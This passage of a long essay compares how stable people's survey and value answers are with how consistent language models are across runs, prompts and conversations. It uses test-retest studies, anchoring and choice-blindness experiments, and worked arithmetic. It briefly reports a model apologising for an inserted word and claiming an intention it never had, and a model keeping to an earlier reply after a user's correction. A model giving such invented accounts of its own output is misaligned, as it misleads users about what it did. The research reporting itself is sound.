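The gain from averaging depends largely on the assumption that the questions share their stable part. If they had nothing in common, averaging ten of them would cancel the stable parts as fast as the noise, and the scale's test-retest correlation would be 0.45, the same as a single question's. More realistically, the questions share only some of it. If 0.25 of each answer's variance is a common stable part and 0.20 is a lasting opinion about that one question, the correlation for ten questions is 0.83.

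The other assumption is that the noise on each question is independent of the noise on the others. But a respondent fills in the whole questionnaire in one sitting, and a bad night that affects her answers about benevolence may affect all her other answers too. If a fifth of the noise comes from the sitting rather than the question, the test-retest correlation of a ten-question score is about 0.75 instead of 0.89. Adding questions can't remove the noise that comes from the sitting.

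Answers to single questions can also be stable. In *Stability and change in New Zealanders' political party support*, Satherley, Osborne and Sibley had thousands of New Zealanders rate how strongly they supported or opposed each of four parties. Ratings made two years apart correlated at 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the party, and ratings made five years apart at 0.51 to 0.77. People's opinions of parties are evidently more stable than most people's judgments about trolley problems.

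### ChatGPT after a chess game, a joke or some C++ code

Kovač and colleagues, the first researchers to compare models with these panels, measured context sensitivity. They used the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is now very old, with greedy decoding. Each question was asked in a fresh context, and the whole questionnaire was repeated with 50 random orders of the answer options. They deliberately varied the text around the question. In one experiment, the question followed a short simulated conversation about chess, grammar, history, a poem or a joke. In another, they wrote it as a chat message, as a configuration file, or as Python, C++ or LaTeX code. In a third, it followed the opening of a Wikipedia article on a music genre.

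None of this bears on how much a respondent values tradition, yet nearly all the value scores shifted. The table gives ipsative correlations. For ChatGPT, it shows the pair of contexts with the lowest correlation in each experiment. Kovač and colleagues took the human figures from the published panels and from research on Swedish soldiers.

| Who answered | What came between the two measurements | Correlation between the two value hierarchies |
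|---|---|---|
| Children, from age 10 | 3 months | 0.83 |
| The same children | 2 years | 0.66 |
| Young adults, from age 20 | 8 years | 0.59 |
| Swedish soldiers | Six months in Afghanistan | 0.75 |
| ChatGPT | A paragraph on gospel, or one on heavy metal | 0.77 |
| ChatGPT | A conversation about grammar, or one about a joke | 0.40 |
| ChatGPT | A chat message, or C++ code | 0.05 |

Four of the ten pairs of conversations and seven of the ten pairs of formats changed the model's value hierarchy more than eight years changed the young adults'. All four of those pairs of conversations included the joke. None of the 15 pairs of music paragraphs produced a change that large, and the largest change among them was about the same size as the change in the soldiers' hierarchy over a tour in a war zone.

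Kovač and colleagues also report mean-level changes, but the effect sizes exaggerate the contrast between ChatGPT and people. The biggest shift in ChatGPT had a Cohen's d of 5.86 (the importance of power, between chat and C++), against 0.53 for the biggest in people. Cohen's d divides a shift by the spread of the scores, which is the spread between individuals, who differ a lot, in the human data, and the spread between 50 shuffles of the answer options given to one model in the ChatGPT data. A shift of half a point gives a d of 0.5 if people's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a d of 5 if the shuffled runs have a standard deviation of 0.1. The ipsative correlations don't have this problem, since each compares one answerer's value hierarchy with its own at another time or in another context.

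There is also no human panel that has filled in the questionnaire once after a joke and once inside a C++ program, so the claim that people would be unaffected is an assumption, though a reasonable one. The nearest human evidence comes from experiments that tried to change values, whereas the models' contexts, such as a paragraph about gospel music, were not meant to. Adolescents who watched a 33-minute film about nature and adventure cared less about conformity afterwards (d = −0.52), and students who read about how compassionate people are cared more about benevolence (d = 0.53).

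A year later, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, repeated the conversation experiment with 21 models from six families, all since superseded. Without a character to play, the best models kept their value hierarchies fairly well. Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B had an ipsative correlation of 0.84 between conversation topics, while some other models were close to zero. The researchers did not call 0.84 human-level stability because a change of topic is a much smaller disturbance than years of growing up. They argue that the comparison can only be evidence against a model, when it does worse than people despite the easier test.

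Models playing characters were less consistent than people. Each model answered as 60 figures from Tolkien's fiction and then as 50 real people, and a correlation measured how well the characters kept their order on each value from one conversation to the next. Mixtral was again the steadiest, at 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people, compared with 0.57 for the children over two years and 0.66 for the young adults over eight. After 43 messages instead of three, its correlation for the fictional characters fell to about 0.15, although each character's own hierarchy of values stayed as steady as before. The correlation fell because the characters had become more alike, and similarity lowers a correlation across characters just as it did across the like-minded judges in the sentencing example.

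The 2024 figures reflect some sampling noise as well as context sensitivity. The models wrote the conversations themselves, using their default sampling settings, so two conversations about chess could differ by chance. The amount of noise can't be worked out from the published correlations.

### GPT-5-mini answering as a thousand Europeans

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) isolated sampling noise by repeating identical prompts. The study turned each of 1,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey into a persona, a list of 31 facts that the model had to answer from. Ten were about the person's country and circumstances, and the other 21 were the person's own answers to a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, then answered 15 other survey questions as that person, on subjects such as trust, religion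 and climate change. It did this three times, each time in a fresh context and at temperature 1.

Two runs gave the same answer 70.5% of the time, and all three runs agreed for 57.9% of the combinations of persona and question. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.825. This is the variance between personas divided by the total variance, so it has the same form as the test-retest correlation, with personas in place of people. Suchecki and Florès also expressed the run-to-run variance as a share of the variance among real respondents' answers.

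| Survey question | Answer options | Two runs match | Intraclass correlation | Run-to-run variance, as a share of the variance among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 4 | 92.1% | 0.645 | 4.5% |
| Should government reduce income differences | 5 | 90.0% | 0.857 | 7.6% |
| Country needs loyalty towards its leaders | 5 | 73.6% | 0.781 | 26.3% |
| Personal responsibility for climate change | 11 | 62.2% | 0.947 | 3.8% |
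| Immigrants make the country better or worse | 11 | 48.0% | 0.868 | 9.2% |
| Mean of all 15 questions | | 70.5% | 0.825 | 9.8% |

Exact agreement between runs and the intraclass correlation rank the questions in nearly opposite orders. Interest in politics has the highest agreement of all 15 questions and the lowest intraclass correlation. In the main survey of 14,000 personas, GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of them, while only a third of the real people chose that option. Because the personas' answers differ so little, the few changes between runs have a large effect on the correlation. On the climate question, the model's answers moved by about a point between runs on an 11-point scale, which greatly reduces exact agreement but barely changes the order of the personas.

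The 70.5% average also depends on the mix of questions. It was about 84% on the eight questions with four or five options and 55% on the seven with 11 options. In the dilemma research, participants repeated their exact rating on a seven-point scale 51% of the time.

The last column is best for comparison with people, because it doesn't depend on how different the personas are. A run-to-run variance of 9.8% corresponds to a test-retest correlation of about 0.90 for people's single answers, since noise is then about a tenth of the variance among them. On the question about leaders, the run-to-run variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74. Nobody retested the survey's respondents on these 15 questions, but 0.90 is well above the 0.66 for single dilemmas after a week. It is also above the correlations for party ratings after two years, though some of those ratings must have really changed.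 On this evidence, GPT-5-mini's sampling noise is smaller than most people's occasion noise on comparable single questions.

However, every run of the model began from the same 31 facts, including 21 value answers that the real person gave once, which helped keep its responses consistent. If she answered the value questions again, some of those answers would change too, and her opinions about climate or immigration might change with them. The model's runs don't include this variation because the persona's value answers are fixed.

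The steadiness lasted at least a week. Suchecki and Florès reran 1,000 personas in a later experiment, eight or nine days after their main survey began, and 69.9% of the answers matched the earlier ones, almost the same rate as for runs on the same day. They used a fixed version of the model, which may be why they saw no shift comparable to the one other researchers found in Claude Haiku 4.5 over six days.

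### Steady answers that do not match the person

GPT-5-mini's answers correlated at only 0.26 with those of the real people behind the personas. A simple statistical formula, fitted to real respondents' answers and given the same facts, reached 0.44. If sampling noise is 17.5% of the variance in the model's answers, averaging enough runs to remove it would raise the model's correlation only to 0.26 / √0.825, or about 0.29.

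Suchecki and Florès attribute the gap to how the model uses the facts. When GPT-5-mini was asked whether children should learn obedience, one item, how much the person cares about following rules, accounted for 67% of the variance in its answers that the persona could predict. Real people who care about following rules also agree more often that children should learn obedience, but far less reliably. Over all 15 questions, the 31 facts predicted 73% of the variance in the model's answers and 19% of the variance in people's.

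Some of that difference could be occasion noise in the people, since nobody can predict noise from a list of facts. *From Five Dimensions to Many*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), reports a similar result. They gave several models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to a 20-question personality test, then had the models answer nine other questionnaires as each person, on subjects such as stress and anxiety. The models reproduced the pattern of correlations between the questionnaires very well but made the correlations too strong, by a factor of 1.42 for Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the models act as idealized participants who leave out the random error in human answers.

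The arithmetic makes this plausible. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that is not noise, and noise multiplies the correlation between two scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.70, people's measured correlations are 0.70 of their true size, and a noiseless participant's would look 1.43 times as strong. But the same factor would appear if the models exaggerated how closely traits go together, and the survey data suggest that they do. Suchecki and Florès calculated that, for noise alone to explain why the facts predict the model's answers so much better than people's, more than three quarters of the variance in people's answers to the typical question would have to be noise. Even the dilemma ratings were far less noisy than that.

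Both of these newer experiments varied context, but less harshly than a C++ program did. Liu and colleagues shuffled the 20 personality questions for Gemini 2.5, then had it predict each answer separately instead of in one batch, and the factor stayed at 1.41 and 1.42. Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential facts for each question, either by deleting the lines or by writing "not recorded" beside them. The remaining facts explained 53.7% as much variation as the full list with deletion and 51.1% as much with the label.

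These results are for whole data sets, so individual answers could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. The survey prompts also always listed the facts and the answer options in the same order. The 0.825 therefore measures only sampling noise, and a persona that repeats its answers at that rate might still answer differently if the prompt listed its values first and its country last.

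## First answers that later answers follow

GPT-5-mini's personas gave consistent answers partly because every run began from the same 21 recorded value answers. Similarly, a person remembers her earlier answers. If she chose her first answer almost by accident and then stuck to it, her later answers would look like evidence of a firm opinion.

### Prices that start from a social security number

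Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, such as a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine, with an average shop price of about $70. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device could hold them to either answer, so they might have to spend real money.

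Students with digits above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cheaper trackball, and more for the highly rated wine than for the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the prices are arbitrary but in a sensible order.

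They explain it with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. She could accept or refuse the ordinary bottle at $25. If she accepts, she has to price both wines at $25 or more, and the rare one higher than the ordinary one. If she refuses, she prices the ordinary bottle below $25. Either set of prices would look to an observer like the product of settled tastes.

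Ariely and colleagues also tested an unpleasant noise that participants heard before pricing it, because the students might have known too little about keyboards and wine. In one experiment, 132 students listened to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. One group considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and a third saw no price. All then stated the smallest payment they would accept for further sounds, nine times in a row. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents, and the gap did not close over the nine rounds.

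Students' own first prices also influenced their later ones. Another 90 students priced three longer sounds, half from shortest to longest and half in reverse.

| Order | First price | Second price | Third price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 for 100 seconds | $5.56 for 300 seconds | $7.15 for 600 seconds |
| Longest first | $5.16 for 600 seconds | $3.65 for 300 seconds | $2.01 for 100 seconds |

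The two groups' first prices were only $1.38 apart, although one group's first sound lasted six times as long as the other's. Each group then adjusted its later prices sensibly from its first one, so the students who began with the longest sound asked for $1.91 less than the other group for the same 300 seconds.

The first number also affected answers more than later ones did. In a further experiment, 44 students considered a price of 10, 50 or 90 cents for each of three different sounds, in rising or falling order. For the third sound, students who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. Ariely and colleagues describe the first decision as "imprinting" a value that was malleable until then. In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, they question whether people can reliably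 tell if a familiar experience is pleasant.

Later studies of the irrelevant number's effect have had mixed results. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found that it had a very weak effect on the prices people put on common goods and none on the prices they put on simple lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported a failed replication. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected in a Data Colada blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that those results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Irrelevant numbers affect guesses about facts more dependably, and a replication with 36 samples found a larger effect on such guesses than the original experiment did.

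It is therefore uncertain how far a social security number can move a price. Even if the effect is weak, people may not have settled on their first price in advance, since that price could still depend on their mood or on whichever comparison came to mind. The order effect in the table does not depend on the digits, though the evidence for it comes from 90 students at one university. The students also gave all their prices in a single sitting, so the experiments do not show whether the first price would still matter a month later.

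### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to change people's recorded answers. They gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions on a clipboard. When a participant turned the page, a strip of paper came away, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left her ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should be allowed to monitor email might now appear to have agreed that it should be forbidden. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

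The same group tried the trick with political questions during a Swedish election campaign and reported that participants noticed at most 22% of the altered answers. Some participants may have noticed but kept quiet out of politeness, and others may never have cared about the issue, so an unchallenged answer doesn't necessarily mean that an opinion changed.

Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, addressed this objection by asking the questions again later in the session and a week later. Participants had corrected about half of the altered answers, but on average their later ratings still moved towards the false answers, and moved further when they had also given reasons for them. Politeness in an interview would hardly change a rating a week later. Believing that they had given an answer seems to have been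 enough to make participants follow it, even though they never gave it.

Models also sometimes accept responsibility for words they did not produce. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaced the word "the" in a model's answer while the model was writing, then let it continue. After "rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, apologised and said it had meant to write something else. A smaller Qwen model attributed the odd word to the user's question. These are single examples, but they resemble the survey participants' explanations, since the apology describes an intention the model could not have had.

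### Whether choosing changes what people like

An answer may also change the opinion behind it. In the standard experiment, which Jack Brehm published in 1956, women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep and then rated them all again. Their ratings of the chosen appliance rose and their ratings of the rejected one fell. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance offers an explanation. As *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) summarises it, conflicting thoughts make a person uncomfortable, and she changes some of them to restore consistency. On this account, wanting a toaster conflicts with having given it up, so she comes to want it less.

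Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that occasion noise in the ratings would make this design produce the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's rating of an appliance is equally likely to be one point above or one point below her true liking for it. She rates a toaster and a radio at 5 each, so her true liking for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. She then chooses the one she likes more, or tosses a coin if she likes them equally.

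| True liking | Chance | True liking for the chosen appliance | True liking for the rejected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 6 | 25% | 6 | 6 |
| Both 4 | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| One 6, one 4 | 50% | 6 | 4 |
| Average | | 5.5 | 4.5 |

When she rates the appliances again, the new errors average zero. The chosen appliance therefore rises from 5 to 5.5 on average and the rejected one falls to 4.5, a gap of one point. This gap reflects a preference she already had before choosing, which her first ratings had missed. Without noise in the ratings, the gap would disappear.

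Chen and Risen tested this by having some participants rate everything twice before choosing. The items these participants later chose had already risen between the two ratings, so the choice can't have caused the rise. A fair experiment has to subtract this artefact, for example by comparing people who choose after the first rating with people who choose after the second. Many experiments have since done this, and a meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) still found that choosing had an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Choosing appears to change preferences, but by less than the older experiments suggested.

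### People who cannot remember their answers

Studies of amnesic patients could help test whether later answers depend on remembering earlier ones. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, had patients and healthy people rank art prints, choose between some of them and rank them again. Although the patients had little memory of their choices, they raised the prints they had chosen and lowered the ones they had rejected about as much as the healthy participants did.

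This looks like a preference that outlasts the memory of the choice behind it, but it could also be an artefact of the experiment's design, which Chen and Risen criticised nine years later. That artefact does not depend on memory. If a patient's first ranking did not quite match her preferences, she would show the same spread after the choice because she still liked the same prints. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to test patients who rank the prints twice before choosing.

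Damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events, seems to make choices less consistent. Enkavi and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for Hippocampal Dependence of Value-Based Decisions*, asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs of snacks. Patients with hippocampal damage made more circular choices than the comparison groups, preferring A to B and B to C but then C to A. Bakkour and colleagues (2019) found that such patients were also slower and more erratic when choosing foods, but not when making judgments about what they saw.

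These findings fit the idea that memory of earlier choices helps keep later ones in line. They fit equally well with the idea that the hippocampus helps people work out how much they want a snack, perhaps by recalling how it tasted. Damage would then make every choice noisier, including the first. Consistency within one session therefore cannot show whether a patient has lost her record of earlier answers or has become worse at producing answers.

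Questioning an amnesic patient twice is a poor substitute for questioning a person twice from the same starting state. The patient usually keeps older memories, including opinions she formed before the injury, and forgetting an answer doesn't return her to the state she was in before she gave it.

### Models with their earlier answers in view

Researchers can remove a model's earlier answer from its input without altering the model. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked several models to choose, at temperature 1, between two possible latitudes for a city, and then asked for a final answer. They either left the first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Before the final answer, they also gave the models advice attributed to a second model, which did not exist. In a neutral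 version, they replaced the advice with "xx" too.

| Model and advice | Changed its answer, first answer visible | Changed its answer, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no advice | 0.7% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o, contrary advice | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrary advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| o1-preview, contrary advice | 36.2% | 81.8% |

Without advice, GPT-4o kept its first answer more than 99% of the time when that answer was visible and about 65% of the time when it was hidden. A user who asked it to confirm an answer within one conversation would have thought it almost perfectly consistent. When the first answer was hidden, the prompt still mentioned it and invited the model to change it, so some of the 35.2% of answers that changed may be due to this odd wording rather than sampling noise. These models are also several generations old.

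Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the models were just copying their first answers. They gave Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, the trivial task of choosing the even number out of two and planted the wrong choice as its first answer. On average across all kinds of advice, the model changed 74.5% of the planted errors but only 8.8% of its own correct answers, so it was still processing the question.

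When the prompt credited the visible answer to another model, the effect disappeared. Gemma then changed the answer about a third of the time, whether it was visible or hidden. The researchers conclude that the model favours an answer because it is its own. That may be right, but the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, so Gemma could have discounted the answer because it seemed unreliable rather than because it came from another model.

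An earlier answer can also affect the answer to a different question, much as the price of one sound affected the price of the next. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He wrote either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured how the probability of "Yes" to the second question changed. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that one token, so it must have caused the change.

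Armstrong traced the effect to one direction in the models' internal activity, a particular combination of the numbers a model computes at each step. When he held that combination at a neutral value, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model, while holding a random direction steady left most of it in place. But a first "Yes" did not always make a second "Yes" more likely, as simple repetition would. Pushing the activity along this direction moved the second answer the opposite way on 0% to 21% of questions in three models without conversational training, and on 14% to 49% in their trained counterparts.

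Models can also follow the content of an earlier answer when its label has changed. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), a model was pressed in conversation towards a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and the options were then shuffled and relabelled. The model chose the old letter about as often as expected by chance, but it chose the wrong answer it had been pressed towards, under its new letter, 55% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another.

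The same persistence can make later replies worse. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined 150 real conversations continued with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, and estimated that earlier replies harmed the new one in about 14% of turns. Most often, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply even after the user tried to correct it. Another model classified the cases, and the researchers checked only some of them by hand.

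But seeing its earlier answers does not always make a model steadier. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same question 30 times in fresh contexts and 30 times in a row within one conversation. The figures for GPT-4o are the average share of answers that went to the option it chose most often in fresh contexts.

| Kind of question | 30 fresh contexts | 30 turns of one conversation |
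|---|---|---|
| Pick one of four options at random | 77% | 29% |
| State a preference | 89% | 68% |
| Hard factual question | 68% | 39% |

The model was right to vary its answers to the random questions, since it could see which options it had already used. Vo and colleagues interpret the change on the other questions as the model correcting its biases. The model may also have changed its answers because a user who asks the same thing 30 times seems to want a different reply. Repeating the question would then work like the instruction to give a new guess in the crowd-within quiz experiments. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt, however, explicitly allowed the model to keep its answer.

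*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a small comparison that used true fresh contexts, found no reliable effect of showing a model its own earlier correct answer. Three models answered a question again either with that answer in view or with no history, and with an instruction to disregard earlier claims. With the answer in view, accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher in two models and about 20 points lower in the third. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the largest group had only 46 questions.

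### Two ways to agree with oneself 95% of the time

Suppose, with invented figures, that Dana and Erik each answer one yes-or-no question many times, and each repeats the previous answer 95% of the time. Dana was nearly undecided at the start, with a 60% chance of saying yes. Since then she has followed her latest answer, repeating it with probability 0.95 and switching with probability 0.05. Erik doesn't use his earlier answers at all. He draws each one afresh, with a probability p of saying yes. For two of his answers to match 95% of the time,

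p² + (1 − p)² = 0.95, so p = (1 + √0.9)/2, or about 0.974.

If several copies of each person started from the same state, two copies of Dana would disagree on the first question with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Two copies of Erik would disagree with probability 2 × 0.974 × 0.026, or about 5%. An ordinary retest that compares one answer with the next would give both people the same score.

A longer record can tell them apart. Dana's answers k questions apart match if she has switched an even number of times in between. Each question multiplies the difference between her chance of matching and her chance of not matching by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so

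Dana's agreement after k questions = (1 + 0.9ᵏ)/2.

| Questions between the two answers | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 67% | 95% |
| 20 | 56% | 95% |

Dana and Erik each change their answer about once in 20 questions on average. When Dana switches from yes to no, she keeps saying no for an average of 20 answers, whereas when Erik says no, he says yes the next time with probability 0.974. In the dilemma study, participants undid roughly a third of their reversals by the third round. Dana would undo 5% of hers and Erik half of his.

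Telling the two kinds of person apart may take a long record, or one that covers many people. Over 20 answers, Dana has a 38% chance of never changing and Erik a 59% chance, so a record with no changes is only weak evidence of which kind of person produced it.

The test also depends on Dana following her latest answer. If she instead returned to her first answer, matching it with probability 0.974 each time, her departures would be as brief as Erik's. Any two of her answers after the first would match 95% of the time, however far apart they were. This pattern is closer to what Ariely and colleagues found, since the first number influenced their students more than the most recent one. Two copies of Dana would still disagree 48% of the time, but no record of her own answers, however long, would reveal it.

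## Whether human stability comes from seeing only one course of each life

Dana's record looks steady, yet two copies of her would disagree on their first answer almost half the time. If real people are like her, they may seem steadier than language models partly because we observe only one copy of each person. Several researchers have made parts of this five-step argument, but nobody seems to have published all of it.

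1. A person's answer is one of several that she might have given.
2. Observers see only one of them, and it shapes her later answers.
3. Her consistency over time therefore doesn't show how far her answers would spread if her life could restart from the same point and take other courses.
4. Researchers do see that spread in a model, because they can run it again from the same input.
5. Some of the apparent gap in stability between people and models therefore comes from the way researchers observe them.

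Psychologists who design tests faced this problem long before language models existed. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error, and it defines the true score as the average over endless independent repetitions. But a person who takes a test again has learned something, got tired or grown used to the format, so the repetitions are not independent. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, explain that Lord and Novick's 1968 textbook gets around this with a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, then "washes his brains" and asks again, many times over. He isn't sure what he thinks, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no, and the share of yes answers is his probability of saying yes.

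Borsboom and colleagues point out that such a story gives the word "probability" something to refer to but is not evidence for any theory. They also hold that no truly independent long run of observations on one unit exists in the real world. A language model comes close to providing one, because a fresh context contains none of its earlier answers.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines two kinds of steadiness for software agents built on language models. Continuity compares the information that defines an agent's identity with the same information one step earlier, while consistency compares the answers that independent runs of one setup give to the same question. An agent can drift a long way in small steps while its continuity stays high. Long-term studies of people measure something closer to continuity.

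### Whether a person could have answered otherwise

One participant in a user study, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), assumed that a person asked the same question ten times would vary the answer but keep the main point. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) provides the best evidence for this and lists three conditions for a fair retest: nothing relevant has changed, respondents don't remember the first asking, and those who drop out are as stable as those who stay. A longer gap between askings makes people more likely to forget the first one, but also gives them more time to learn something new.

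Their solution is a method from Clayton and colleagues. Each respondent chooses between two invented candidates, judges a few similar pairs, and then sees the first pair again moments later. Clayton and colleagues surveyed 9,472 people this way, and none mentioned a repeated question. Jenke and King report in their supplementary appendix that people who said they remembered the first question did not recall it more accurately.

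Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents gave a different answer the second time. If everyone were equally inconsistent, each person would give their more frequent answer about 87% of the time. The 23.0% would also fit a population in which 46% toss a coin and the rest never change. Respondents who spent two seconds on a pair were no more consistent than if they had tossed a coin. The rate of changed answers fell as respondents took longer, but levelled off at about 22% after ten seconds.

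The rate depended heavily on the question. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long-winded question about environmental regulation that used a seven-point scale.

Jenke and King attribute much of this to what they call intrinsic human stochasticity, meaning variation in the person rather than flaws in the questionnaire. In one experiment they tracked respondents' eyes by webcam. People whose gaze took a more different path on the repeated pair were more likely to change their answer. To estimate the eye tracker's own error, the researchers filmed one respondent and played the film to the tracker twice. The two recordings differed by 258 on their distance measure, compared with an average of 653 for live respondents, so they estimate that at least 60% of the difference in gaze paths came from the people.

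The argument holds if details irrelevant to the question would have changed a person's answer. None of this proves that she could answer differently in exactly the same state, since her eyes may have taken another path because she had just shifted in her chair. But a model also gives the same answer every time if its seed and everything else stay the same, and its answers still vary when the seed does.

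Another set of Jenke and King's experiments is weaker evidence of random choice than it seems. In the first, respondents learned that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and for the country, then voted in four contests with the same odds. Always choosing A gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of respondents did something else, and the average over eight such experiments was 50.5%. Jenke and King see this as support for random choice, perhaps through probability matching, in which people choose each option as often as it is likely to be right. Someone who matches at these odds picks the better candidate only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 75% for someone who always picks A. But a person who deliberately casts three votes for A and one for B is following a rule and could cast the same four votes tomorrow, so splitting votes shows that people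 don't maximize their chances of being right, not that they answer at random.

### How far copies of one person could spread

How much copies of a person would differ depends on when their lives diverge. If they diverge just before a question, a disguised retest gives a fair estimate of how often they would disagree, because a person who doesn't recognise the question is in much the same position as one who has never answered it. Participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues split almost evenly on one kidney-allocation pair, but two answers by the same person still matched about 80% of the time. Copies who diverged that morning would presumably match about as often, so there is little hidden variation to support the argument.

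Now suppose the copies part at the age of ten. They have different teachers and friends, and perhaps different religions, and no retest can measure how far apart they end up. Single answers from many strangers do set a limit, though. Let p be the probability that a person chooses Patient A, counting all the courses her life could have taken since she was ten, and let P be the average of p over everyone. Then

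copies match = average of [p² + (1 − p)²],

strangers match = P² + (1 − P)²,

and the first figure exceeds the second by twice the variance of p. On average, copies must therefore match at least as often as strangers do, provided they grow up in the same society. If 95% of people choose Patient A, strangers match 90.5% of the time, and so must copies, however early they part. If people split evenly, the floor is 50%, which rules out nothing. A large hidden spread is possible only on questions that divide people.

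Retests are also easiest to disguise where people have least at stake. An examiner may not recognise a smudged fingerprint after seven months, but a woman asked again whether she believes in God will notice that she has heard the question before. Retests on such subjects cannot be disguised, so her earlier answers may have helped to produce the later ones.

King would probably reply that her convictions are firm anyway. The abstract of his talk *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics* concludes that people's preferences are stable and change only with reason, while their survey responses are error-prone. In the longer paper, he and Jenke note that advertisers, candidates and even dictators have had little success in changing people's preferences. That is good evidence that convictions last, but weaker evidence about how people formed them. If Mr. Brown favours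 the United Nations because of one inspiring teacher, he may be just as hard to argue out of it as someone who was always going to favour it.

### Why one person cannot be run again

The obstacle is familiar from medical trials, where a patient who has taken a drug can't also have gone without it. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Researchers can get around it by assuming that the thing they test stays the same over time and that the first trial doesn't affect the second. This is reasonable for a light switch, and sometimes for a person if the repeated trial is well disguised. Otherwise, they can randomly assign people to groups and compare the averages.

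Ariely and colleagues used the second approach when they set each student's first price from the digits of their social security number. The experiment shows how far a random number moved the average price, but it can't show how far the number moved any one student's price, or which students would have named the same price whatever their digits. The range of courses a whole life could have taken is harder still to study, because it depends on accidents that nobody has listed and no experimenter could assign.

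The psychologist Peter Molenaar similarly warned in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004) that variation between people describes variation within one person only if everyone follows the same statistical process and that process stays the same over time. A common example is that faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slower ones, but a typist who speeds up makes more. People meet neither condition, because they differ from one another and they learn. Fresh runs of one unchanged model meet both, so we can learn as much about the model from a hundred simultaneous runs as from a hundred successive ones.

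Researchers often compare variation between people with variation between runs of one model, though the two are different in kind. Yagubyan sets the model graders' 86% consistency beside published human figures of 81% and 66%. The human figures appear to show how often different people agree with one another, while the 86% is how often one model gives its most common answer. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated runs at temperature 1 reproduced 72% of the variability among people for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. Suchecki and Florès found that the variance between runs of GPT-5-mini was 12.0% of the human variance that their persona facts left unexplained. These figures matter to anyone who wants simulated respondents to vary as much as a population, but they can't show whether a model is steadier than a person.

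Two other papers draw the distinction more carefully. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) suggests that prompting one model repeatedly resembles asking one person many times. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) goes further and describes variation across runs as noise around a single fixed judgment, and variation across people as real differences in interpretation. Its model gave the highest possible rating in every trial with the word "only", even at temperature 1, which fits the description of runs. The description of people is too strong, because each person's single answer also contains occasion noise.

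### What a model starts again from

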